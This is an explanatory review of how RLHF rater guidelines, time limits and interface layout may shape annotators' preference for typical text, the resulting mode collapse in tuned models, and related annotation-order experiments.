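# How rater instructions, time limits and interface design affect annotators' preference for typical text

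## How preference labels are collected and why familiar text has an advantage

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but hasn't been trained on what people want from an answer. Developers of chat assistants usually then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters compare the model's outputs and pick the better one, following written instructions, called guidelines, on what to value and how to decide. Each choice they record is a preference label, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters picked.

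Raters tend to favour typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns a high probability given the prompt. Even a small preference in each judgment can matter a good deal, because training can amplify it until the model gives the same few answers where many good ones exist, which researchers call mode collapse. The people who design the collection task control the guidelines, the time allowed for each judgment and how the texts appear on screen, so it would be useful to know whether any of these affects the raters' preference.

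### From a prompt to a tuned model

Suppose a user asks a model for a joke about coffee, and the model writes two answers. Both examples here come from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The first is a stock joke that the paper uses to illustrate mode collapse: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" The second is less usual: "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself." Assume that the two are equally good. Some readers will disagree, but the example only requires a pair of answers that a rater can't choose between on quality.

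Before a rater sees a pair of outputs, the developer usually contracts with a data company, and the two then agree on long guidelines covering details, corner cases and priorities, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The company delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract of about $500,000. The developer uses the first weeks for calibration and expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers also prefer to collect labels on outputs from the model they are about to tune, or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways.

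The rater reads both jokes and chooses between them. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. In that case, and in others that Lambert mentions, the developers trained only on the direction of the choice. A rater who found the jokes indistinguishable and moved the marker one step towards the police report therefore contributed the same label as a rater who thought the police report was much better.

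The label then feeds a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, the vertical bar means "given", and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of outputs A and B as answers to x. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, so the right-hand side is A's share of the total. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five to both does not change the probability. During training, the developers adjust the reward model so that its scores give a high probability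 to the choices that raters made.

The formula does not include the rater's reason for a choice. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the score represents whatever aspects of the response the rater was using. If raters compare jokes, for example, a developer who looks only at the labels cannot tell whether the score measures how funny a joke is or how familiar it is.

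Zhang and colleagues make the two ingredients explicit by splitting the score:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log base(y | x) + noise

In this version, y is an output, q is its true quality for the task, and base(y | x) is the probability a base model assigns to y given the prompt x. The typicality weight α measures how strongly a text's typicality raises its chance of being preferred when quality is held fixed. The estimate from one public dataset is about 0.6. The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared.

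Suppose the base model assigns the police report joke twice the probability of the gap year joke, and α is 0.5. The two coffee jokes are equal in quality, so the quality terms cancel. The gap in scores is then 0.5 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.35, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the police report, the stock joke, a 59% chance of winning. A team that looked through a few dozen such pairs would probably not notice such a small preference.

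In the last step the developers tune the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Call the strength of that penalty β. When the starting point is the base model, the best possible solution to this problem has a known form. It multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(r/β). Putting the split score into that expression gives

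tuned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x)^γ × exp(q(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". With no typicality bias α is zero, γ is one, and two jokes of equal quality keep the odds that they had in the base model, here two to one. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ is 6, and the odds become two to the sixth power, or 64 to one. If these were the only two coffee jokes in the world, the tuned model would tell the police report more than 98 times in a hundred. The raters had preferred it 59 times in a hundred.

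Real training stops short of this ideal solution, so the arithmetic shows the direction and mechanism of the effect better than it predicts its size. Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as an addition to earlier explanations, which blamed reward models that cannot represent varied preferences or tuning methods that amplify the majority's taste. Still, the derivation shows that even a weak preference for stock answers among raters can produce a model that gives little else, if that preference is consistent and the prompts have many answers that are about equally good.

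### Why the familiar pleases

Psychological research on exposure may help explain why raters prefer familiar text. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing, even if it comes with no reward or useful information.

Part of his evidence came from word counts. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "possible" and "impossible", and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the favoured word was also the more common one in print. The 77 pairs on which the students agreed most included six exceptions. Causation could run in either direction, since people may write more often about what they like.

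His experiments are better evidence on that point. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, participants saw nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of men's faces 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times each, so that only the number of exposures varied. Liking rose with exposure. Later studies found the effect with a broad range of materials, though its size depends on the kind of stimulus, the stimulus's complexity, how long each exposure lasts and how soon the rating follows.

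The effect of exposure also has a limit. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled results from many experiments. According to Simply Psychology's summary, liking follows an inverted U, rising over the first exposures and falling after too many. A rater who has seen the police-report joke twice may therefore like it more, while one who has judged coffee jokes all week may be sick of them. The exposure experiments don't establish where a working rater falls on this curve, and the answer probably differs between a professional and a casual user.

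The mere-exposure experiments also differ from the rating task because they showed people the same item again. A rater may well have seen a particular joke before, but most typical text is a new sequence of words, and only its vocabulary, layout or plot structure is familiar. The mere-exposure effect therefore supports the typicality hypothesis directly only when outputs repeat text the rater has already seen, and otherwise by analogy.

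### Ease, and what people take it for

Processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text, links the two cases because it does not require an exact repeat. Zhang and colleagues, citing Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) and Alter and Oppenheimer (2009), write that people automatically perceive content that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality. They add two related ideas from psychology: content that comes readily to mind seems more likely, and people examine information less critically when it fits what they already expect. A pun in question-and-answer form fits most people's idea of a joke very well, and the remark about the gap year fits it a little less well.

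Fluency may also explain the mere exposure effect. On this account, repeated exposure makes a thing easier to perceive. People notice the ease but not its source, and take it as a sign that the thing is good. Psychologists call this mistake misattribution. The thesis *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* calls perceptual fluency plus misattribution "the most widely accepted theory" of repeated exposure effects.

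On this account, liking depends on a mistake about the source of the ease, so people who learn the true source should discount it. This matters for anyone who writes guidelines. A rater who thinks "this reads smoothly because I have heard it before" has a reason to lower their first impression of the text. The effect should also be largest when people do not recognise what they have seen, because then they cannot trace the ease to earlier exposure. Some laboratory results fit this prediction. In two experiments, liking later increased more for images shown for 5 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, than for images shown for 500 milliseconds.

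Other results do not fit this explanation. Fox and Burns's *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* reports three experiments that failed to reproduce the effect with stimuli participants did not recognise. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people who mentally rehearsed letters, pronounceable non-words or abstract images during the exposures came to like them more than people who did not rehearse, a result the widely accepted theory does not explain. The evidence that people like what is familiar is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. It is reasonable to hope that a warning will lead raters to discount ease of processing, but not to assume it, because that ease may not have driven their choices.

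### Is typical text really easier to read?

So far typical text and easy text have looked like much the same thing. There is a good reason to connect them, which runs through a quantity called surprisal. The surprisal of a word measures how unexpected it is after the words before it:

S(w) = −log P(w | the preceding words)

A word that is certain has a surprisal of zero. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in 64 has a surprisal of 6. Reading research has found that less predictable words generally take longer to read, so surprisal is a rough measure of reading effort. The surprisals of all the words in an output, computed with a base model given the prompt, add up to minus the log-probability in the formula for α, so typical text has low surprisal by definition.

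A recent comparison suggests that typical text may not always be easier to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 500 news articles by 50 authors, keeping the same facts. The model refused four, which left 496 pairs. The researchers then estimated reading times with their own model, trained on recordings of people's eye movements.

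| Average per article | Human original | Model rewrite | Mean change within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal per word piece | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Number of words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The rewrites were more predictable, but their predicted reading time per word was slightly longer because they used longer and rarer words. Their total reading time was slightly shorter only because they had fewer words. A rare word can be quite predictable in its context, so a rewrite can use rarer words and still be more predictable. Within the pairs, the more a rewrite lowered surprisal, the less its time per word tended to rise, though word length mattered more.

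These differences are small, and they are predictions, since no one recorded readers' eye movements on the 496 rewrites. On texts with real recordings, the model's average error was about 15 milliseconds per word, several times the 3.5-millisecond difference in the table. Such errors can average out over hundreds of pairs, but Cekini and colleagues say that their tests do not directly establish the model's accuracy for small differences between individual texts. The texts were also all news, and the study compared a person's writing with a model's, whereas a rater usually compares two model outputs.

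Even so, the result is enough reason not to treat a preference for typical text as a preference for easy text. Raters might like expected phrasing but dislike long words, which would give them one reason to favor a bland answer in heavy prose and another to mark it down. An intervention aimed at ease, such as asking raters to distrust text that reads smoothly, might not change their preference for expected content.

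### Clarity is a virtue

A rater who prefers easy text may still be doing the job correctly, because easy text is often better text. Lambert gives "clearer" as the first example of what can make a chosen answer better than the alternative. Fluency was also an official criterion in older work on evaluating generated text, though there it meant well-formed, natural language, a property of the text rather than a feeling in the reader. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. A good answer to that prompt depends largely on familiar words and a predictable order, so a reward model that learned to score them highly there would be accurate.

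The objection is right about many prompts, perhaps most, but it leaves two cases. In one, the easy text is worse, but its ease hides the flaw. Another example in *Bridging the Gap* shortens a passage about the promise of AI and its ethical problems to "AI can change industries." The sample feedback gives this full marks for fluency but 0.7 for relevance because it omits the ethical concerns. Scoring the two aspects separately lets a rater record that omission, which a rater giving one overall verdict may overlook because the sentence reads well.

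The coffee jokes are different because both are clear on first reading. The police report joke is more probable but no clearer, so if raters still choose it more often, clarity cannot justify their preference.

The definition of α holds quality fixed because being easy to read can make an answer better. A preference for typical text is a bias only where it exceeds what ease of reading adds to the answer's quality. This excess is harder to isolate than to define, because isolating it requires a measure of quality that includes clarity. A study that holds only factual correctness fixed will count some sound judgments about clarity as typicality bias.

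### Where guidelines, time and display come in

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters produce them under instructions, in a cultural context, under time pressure and with possible ambiguity, and two reasonable raters may disagree. The task designer chooses several of these conditions, and each could affect a different point in the labeling process.

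Guidelines could change what counts as quality. If they list originality (how far a text departs from what is usual for its prompt) among the things to value, the coffee jokes are no longer tied and the gap year joke should win, though it may not be the better joke, because originality does not by itself make a text good. Guidelines could also keep the same criteria but warn raters that a familiar text may seem better than it is, which relies on raters discounting their own impressions. Or they could give a rule for ties, so that raters do not settle them by habit. Any guidelines will have limits, however. Lambert notes that some biases in preference data reflect human tendencies that the people who write labelling criteria often do not think to include.

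Time could matter because raters notice at once how easy a text is to read, while other reasons for preferring it may take longer to notice. The police report makes sense immediately. The gap year requires the reader to connect a cold drink with an aimless young traveller, and a rater with five seconds may move on before doing so. If so, more time would weaken the preference for typical text, and some accounts of liking do distinguish a quick first reaction from a slower second one. But raters could just as well spend the extra time rereading, or finding arguments for a choice they have already made. Raters who choose their own pace also slow down on hard pairs and hurry through easy ones, so a link between their speed and their choices shows little about what a time limit would do. To test that, the study's designer has to set the time.

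The interface determines what raters see when they choose. The police report may seem like a decent joke when shown alone, but next to a fresher joke it may seem stale, or it may make the fresher one seem odd. A tie button lets raters report that they see no difference, which the eight-point scale doesn't allow. Features unrelated to the text could also affect ratings. For example, Lambert says users of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. He calls interface design more of an art than a science, because there is little good research on how subtle interface changes affect users.

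## Measuring raters' preference for typical text

Checking whether raters tend to choose the more probable of two outputs is easy. Estimating α is harder because good answers may also be more probable, so quality has to be held fixed. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored each model answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used correctness as a stand-in for true quality, the q in the reward equation, and helpfulness as a stand-in for the reward, which left α to estimate.

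### Pairs with equal correctness

They formed 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, each with two answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness score. The quality terms cancel within each pair, so if the equation is right, any systematic difference in helpfulness must come from typicality. HelpSteer's raters scored answers rather than choosing between them, so a "preference" here means only that one answer had the higher helpfulness score.

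To measure typicality, Zhang and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They averaged the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Call that average L. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in L as its input:

P(A more helpful than B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α(L_A − L_B))]

If α is zero, the formula gives one half for every pair. Another regression used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a second input.

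| Pairs | Base model | α | Standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness (6,874) | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| Equal correctness (6,874) | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| All, adjusted for correctness (28,283) | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 28 points |
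| All, adjusted for correctness (28,283) | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 | 29 points |

The last column can be read as a comparison between two equally correct answers that differ in L by one standard deviation. Under the Llama estimate, the more typical answer has about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score and the other has about a 41% chance, a difference of 17 points before rounding.

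The full set of pairs has a lower α than the matched pairs, so the preference per nat (the unit of natural logarithms) is slightly weaker. Its effect per standard deviation is larger because its pairs differ more in typicality. Dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by α gives a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats in the matched pairs and 1.3 nats in the full set.

The matched estimates are about eight or nine standard errors from zero, so chance does not plausibly explain them. Zhang and colleagues reported the same α values and pair count in their ICLR 2026 submission as in their October 2025 preprint. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they repeated the claim of typicality bias but gave no value for α.

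### What equal correctness leaves unequal

Two equally correct answers can still differ in completeness, tone, length and clarity, so α may include a sound preference for clarity. Suppose, as an invented example, that answers one nat per token more typical are on average clearer, and that the added clarity merits 0.3 more reward. Then roughly 0.3 of the estimated 0.57 would reflect good judgment, and the bias would be about 0.27.

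Text length is a less obvious problem. A model has little context at the start of a text, so the opening tokens tend to have low probabilities, and they make up more of the average in a short text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) encountered this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they measured how predictable model-written stories were. One "story" was the single word "Silence". Scored without its prompt, it had an average surprisal of 6.2 nats per token, about three times the average for base-model stories scored with their prompts. To correct for this, they placed the writing prompt before each story and averaged over only the story's tokens.

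Zhang and colleagues' reward equation also conditions on the prompt, which should remove most of the problem. But the end of a long answer still has more context than its beginning, so longer answers may look somewhat more typical per token. If raters also find longer answers more helpful, α will include part of the effect of length.

These omissions probably make the estimate too high. But it could also be too low, because the correctness scores came from human raters, and according to the psychology research that Zhang and colleagues cite, people perceive text that is easy to process as more truthful. If raters miss a small error in a smooth, typical answer, it gets the same correctness score as a correct but awkward one. The regression then treats the two answers as equally correct, so its estimate leaves out the part of the bias that is already in the correctness scores.

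The kind of prompt is a more serious limitation. Correctness scores make sense for questions that have correct answers, but neither coffee joke is correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues expect typicality to matter most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories, because it then breaks ties. Applying 0.57 to jokes assumes that raters weigh familiarity the same way when judging humour as when judging an explanation, and the HelpSteer regression does not test that.

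### Building pairs that differ only in typicality

An experiment could avoid the statistical adjustment by having raters choose within pairs of texts that are equally good but not equally typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such pairs for a study of models used as judges. They used Zephyr, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and twelve prompts for very short stories.

Asking the model for a response with a probability under 10% did not measurably change how predictable its stories were. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar instruction to users who want more varied output, though they report that it works better with more capable models.

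Raising the model's temperature setting, which makes it pick improbable tokens more often, did increase surprisal, by an average of 0.77 nats per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini also generated ordinary stories and paired more predictable ones with less predictable ones, which gave a smaller gap of 0.18.

They then read four pairs from each of these two sets without knowing which story in a pair was the less typical one, and scored every story from 1 to 5 for coherence and fit to the prompt. They had decided beforehand that a set would pass only if every less typical story scored at least 3 and the median score of those stories was at least 4. Both sets failed. In one high-temperature story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries.

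Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. The two readers judged the more predictable story better in six pairs and more creative in six.

Eight pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, the readers had designed the study, and they had picked half of the pairs for being extreme. Still, the failure shows how a measurement of α can go wrong. If a researcher makes atypical text by raising the temperature, raters may reject it because it is broken, and the researcher will record that as a preference for typical text. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest using a stronger writer, or human-written stories that already have human quality ratings.

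### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler test on four other preference datasets. Most of these have no separate scores for correctness and helpfulness, so the researchers could not fit α. Instead, they took 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred output had the higher likelihood under each of five base models, which ranged from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

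Raters preferred the more probable of the two outputs in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so even the 54% result is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the test doesn't control for quality. A base model trained on a lot of text will often assign a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one, and to a grammatical sentence than to a garbled one. Raters who chose purely on quality could therefore produce a rate above 50%. The rate was higher with larger base models, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a stronger typicality effect. But larger models also learn more from their training text, so their probabilities may track quality more closely.

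OpenAI's TL;DR summaries and HelpSteer2 have human labels, UltraFeedback has GPT-4 labels, and Skywork Preference has a mixture. So only the results for TL;DR and HelpSteer2 are straightforward evidence about human raters.

A model's labels might show more typicality bias than a person's. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that model judges give predictable text higher scores than human raters do. They also cite Tutone and colleagues (2026), whose model judge preferred the style typical of AI writing to the less predictable style of human stories.

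In their main experiment, the researchers tested whether training gives a judge this preference. They used two families of small models, Zephyr and OLMo-2, and tested each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and after further training on preference labels. At each stage, the model compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and estimated how far its choice moved towards the more predictable story, with length held fixed.

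When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for predictable stories exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point, on the central estimate. The 95% upper bound on the increase was about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Each pair compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable writing was hard to separate from a preference for a particular stage's writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore claim only that they did not detect the expected growth. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a judge could already prefer predictable stories before this training begins.

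To check the judges' competence, the researchers paired stories with copies whose words they had put in random order. Every judge could pick the real story when asked which was better, but all the trained judges failed when asked which was more creative. On that question, Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Small models like these would be poor substitutes for human raters in a study of originality.

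### From the labels to the tuned model

The HelpSteer estimate matters because of what training does with it. For a given prompt x, developers look for a tuned model that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [tuned(y | x) / base(y | x)]

where both averages run over the tuned model's own outputs. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model has drifted from the base model.

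At the best solution, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total, so r(x, y) − β log [tuned(y | x) / base(y | x)] must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives the solution already stated, in which exp(r/β) multiplies the base model's probability. The term α log base in the reward becomes a factor base^(α/β), and multiplying that by base gives base^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

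If an unusual output is better than a typical one by α times the difference in their log-likelihoods, its higher quality cancels the raters' preference for typical text, and the odds between the two outputs stay at their original value.

The derivation also assumes that training starts from the base model, but developers often start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The formula then multiplies the starting model's probability by base^(α/β) and exp(q/β). The typicality bias still contributes the factor base^(α/β), but to a distribution that may already be narrow.

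### The per-token problem

This derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole text, which is the sum over its tokens, but for the HelpSteer estimate Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token. For a text of 100 tokens, the sum is 100 times the average, so putting 0.57 straight into γ = 1 + α/β greatly exaggerates the effect.

For texts that are all n tokens long, the exponent that matches the fitted α is 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57, β = 0.1 and n = 100, the exponent is 1.057, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 6.7. Even an exponent this close to 1 can have a noticeable effect, because it applies to the probabilities of whole texts, which are extremely small and can differ by large factors.

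If two 100-token stories are equally good but the more typical one has a log-likelihood 0.2 nats per token higher, its reward is higher by 0.57 × 0.2, or 0.114, and a rater would prefer it about 53% of the time. Tuning multiplies the typical story's odds by the exponential of this gap divided by β, which is exp(1.14), or about 3.1. Applying 0.57 to the whole-text difference of 20 nats would instead multiply the odds by exp(114), a 50-digit number.

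Suppose that the base model writes typical and unusual stories equally often, that all are equally good, and that each typical story is 0.2 nats per token more probable than each unusual one. The tuned model would then write typical stories about 76% of the time. If better guidelines halved α, the multiplier would fall to about 1.8 and the share of typical stories to 64%.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. At a difference of 0.6 nats per token, about one standard deviation in the matched HelpSteer pairs, the multiplier is 31. Halving α lowers it to 5.5, and doubling β has the same effect because the formula uses only their ratio.

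The correction also shrinks the predicted effect of tuning on the coffee jokes. With an α of 0.5 for the whole text, tuning raised the odds from 2:1 to 64:1. If 0.5 is a per-token value and each joke has about 15 tokens, the odds rise only to about 2.5:1. Typicality bias alone would then not explain why a model tells the police report joke every time. Either some other cause would have to contribute, or α would have to be much larger for jokes than for HelpSteer answers.

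Refitting α to whole-text likelihoods would match the derivation, but every extra token lowers the total, so longer texts would nearly always look less typical. Raters who like thorough answers could then seem to dislike typical text, and α might even be negative. When texts differ in length, no single factor converts one version of α into the other. Comparing α between two task designs is safer than interpreting its absolute size, if both estimates use the same unit and similar texts.

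### Diversity lost without preference labels

Some of the sameness in tuned models arises before training on preference labels. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied two model families, Zephyr and OLMo-2, and measured how predictable each family's stories were to the other family's base model. In both families, nearly all the change happened before the preference stage. Zephyr's stories had 24.9% lower surprisal per token than its base model's stories after supervised fine-tuning, and 24.0% lower after training on preference labels. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%.

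The study covers ten prompts, and a model could write many predictable stories that still differ from one another. But if raters' labels were the main cause, one would expect a further drop at the preference stage, and an outside reader found none. Each family's own final model did score the later stories as more familiar, so preference training may have narrowed the writing in a way specific to each family.

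Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured variety by having models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and using another model to label features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the instruction-tuned versions, larger models produced less varied stories. In further training runs, adding more fine-tuning examples also reduced variety. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning passes on the narrow range of content in its examples, and that larger models copy that range more closely.

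Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. They measure the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or a similar score based on how alike the answers are. They then divide the model's value by the value for the human answers it is meant to match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

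They fine-tuned four models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data the ratios for all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides. They also proved that the difference in coincidence probability cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that learns the human distribution well must reproduce its diversity.

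The two studies are consistent if supervised fine-tuning brings the diversity of a model's output closer to that of its training examples. Survey answers from thousands of people vary much more than a typical set of instruction examples.

More data will not correct typicality bias in the same way, because a developer who collects ten times as many labels under the same conditions will get a more precise estimate of the same biased reward. Skobelev and colleagues note that the narrowing effects of preference training persist as the number of preference labels grows. To reduce α, the developer has to change how raters choose and then check the effect in the labels rather than in the finished model, whose variety also depends on its fine-tuning examples.

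## How question wording and task layout change labels

Developers can reduce α by changing the collection task only if labels depend on the task as well as the text. Survey researchers have studied this kind of dependence for decades. People answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite this example and add that opinion questions are more sensitive to such changes than factual ones. Judging which of two coffee jokes is better is clearly a matter of opinion. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that findings from survey research could improve both training data and human feedback.

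A designer can change a question's wording, the order in which raters answer questions or see texts, or the layout, meaning what appears together on a screen. Many experiments change two of these at once, which makes their results harder to apply. In the experiments below, raters labelled hate speech, scored chatbot answers or chose between routes on a map. The results show that labels can change while the material stays the same, but the experiments did not measure typicality, so they do not show how much α would change.

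### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues recruited 917 raters in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a labelling task. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, which raters could reopen at any time. A tweet could count as both. Each rater labelled up to 50 tweets, and three raters labelled each tweet in each version.

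| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

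The highest share of hate-speech labels was 6.7 percentage points above the lowest, making it a quarter larger. This gap would be about ten standard errors if every label were independent. Labels from the same rater are not independent, so the true number of standard errors is lower, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Raters who saw both categories on one screen used both labels least often. This version also replaced two yes-or-no questions with a list of boxes. Some raters may have ticked one box and moved on, settling for a good-enough answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. Seeing the two categories together may also have led raters to exaggerate the difference between them. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they write that they should have added a version with the boxes in reverse order. They suspect that the one-screen layout is the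 most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

The two versions with two screens per tweet differ only in question order. Asking about hate speech second lowered the share of hate-speech labels from 29.6% to 28.2% but hardly changed the share of offensive labels. Kern and colleagues report the drop as statistically significant, but 1.4 points is only about two standard errors even if every label is independent, so this is fairly weak evidence.

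Order mattered more when raters went through all their tweets twice. They labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they judged offensiveness in the first pass and 54.4% when they judged it in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters got tired or bored by the second pass, though they did not test this. If they are right, the order effect is partly due to the length of the task, and a shorter session might remove it.

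### Models trained on the five sets of labels

A change in labels matters less if it doesn't affect the models trained on them. To check whether it does, Kern and colleagues used the labels from each version to train a separate set of classifiers based on BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They tested every classifier on held-out tweets with labels from all five versions and averaged the results over ten training runs.

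The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a given label and its accuracy on tweets without it. It ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models trained on labels from the version that used two screens and asked about offensive language first were the best at detecting offensive language and the worst at detecting hate speech.

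Comparing the models' predictions is more informative than comparing their accuracy. Kern and colleagues did this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. (It is unrelated to the typicality weight α.) On offensive language, the models from the four versions with separate questions had agreement of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the one-screen model.

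Individual raters' mistakes tend to average out when a model learns from thousands of labels. The one-screen difference did not average out, so it was probably systematic. For hate speech, no version stood out in this way, and agreement between models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

A reward model, like a BERT classifier, learns from many labels at once, so a consistent effect of layout could pass into both in the same way. But they are different kinds of model, and we can't predict the size of an effect on stories from an experiment on tweets.

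Kern and colleagues conclude that none of the five versions was clearly superior, and recommend using several in the same data collection. This would keep the quirks of one layout from affecting every label, but it would not remove a preference for typical text if raters have it under every layout.

### What raters answer and read beforehand

An earlier experiment found larger effects of question order, though the order was not the only thing that changed. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), the researchers compared a single question about both categories with separate questions about each. Kern and colleagues give the results:

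| Question format | Hate speech | Offensive language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech asked first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language asked first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

The team's slides on preliminary results, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), report that 1,007 raters labelled 20 tweets. When the hate speech question came first, raters saw the offensive language question only if they answered "no". When the offensive language question came first, they saw the hate speech question only if they answered "yes".

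The quickest answer depended on the question order. A "yes" finished the tweet when hate speech came first, and a "no" finished it when offensive language came first. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents sometimes give incorrect answers to avoid follow-up questions. If some raters did the same, there should be more hate-speech labels in the first case and fewer labelled tweets overall in the second, which is what happened. The order could also have changed how raters understood the categories, and the experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

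A preference task could accidentally give raters an incentive to choose typical text. Suppose an interface asks for a written explanation whenever a rater chooses the less conventional of two stories. Raters who want to finish quickly would choose the conventional story more often, even if their taste had not changed. Designers who want explanations should therefore request them after every choice or after a random sample of choices.

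The order of the tweets also seemed to affect the labels. Raters labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point gap is much larger than any between Kern and colleagues' five versions, though the slides describe it only as "some evidence" of an order effect. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) also found that raters' judgments changed with the order of the items.

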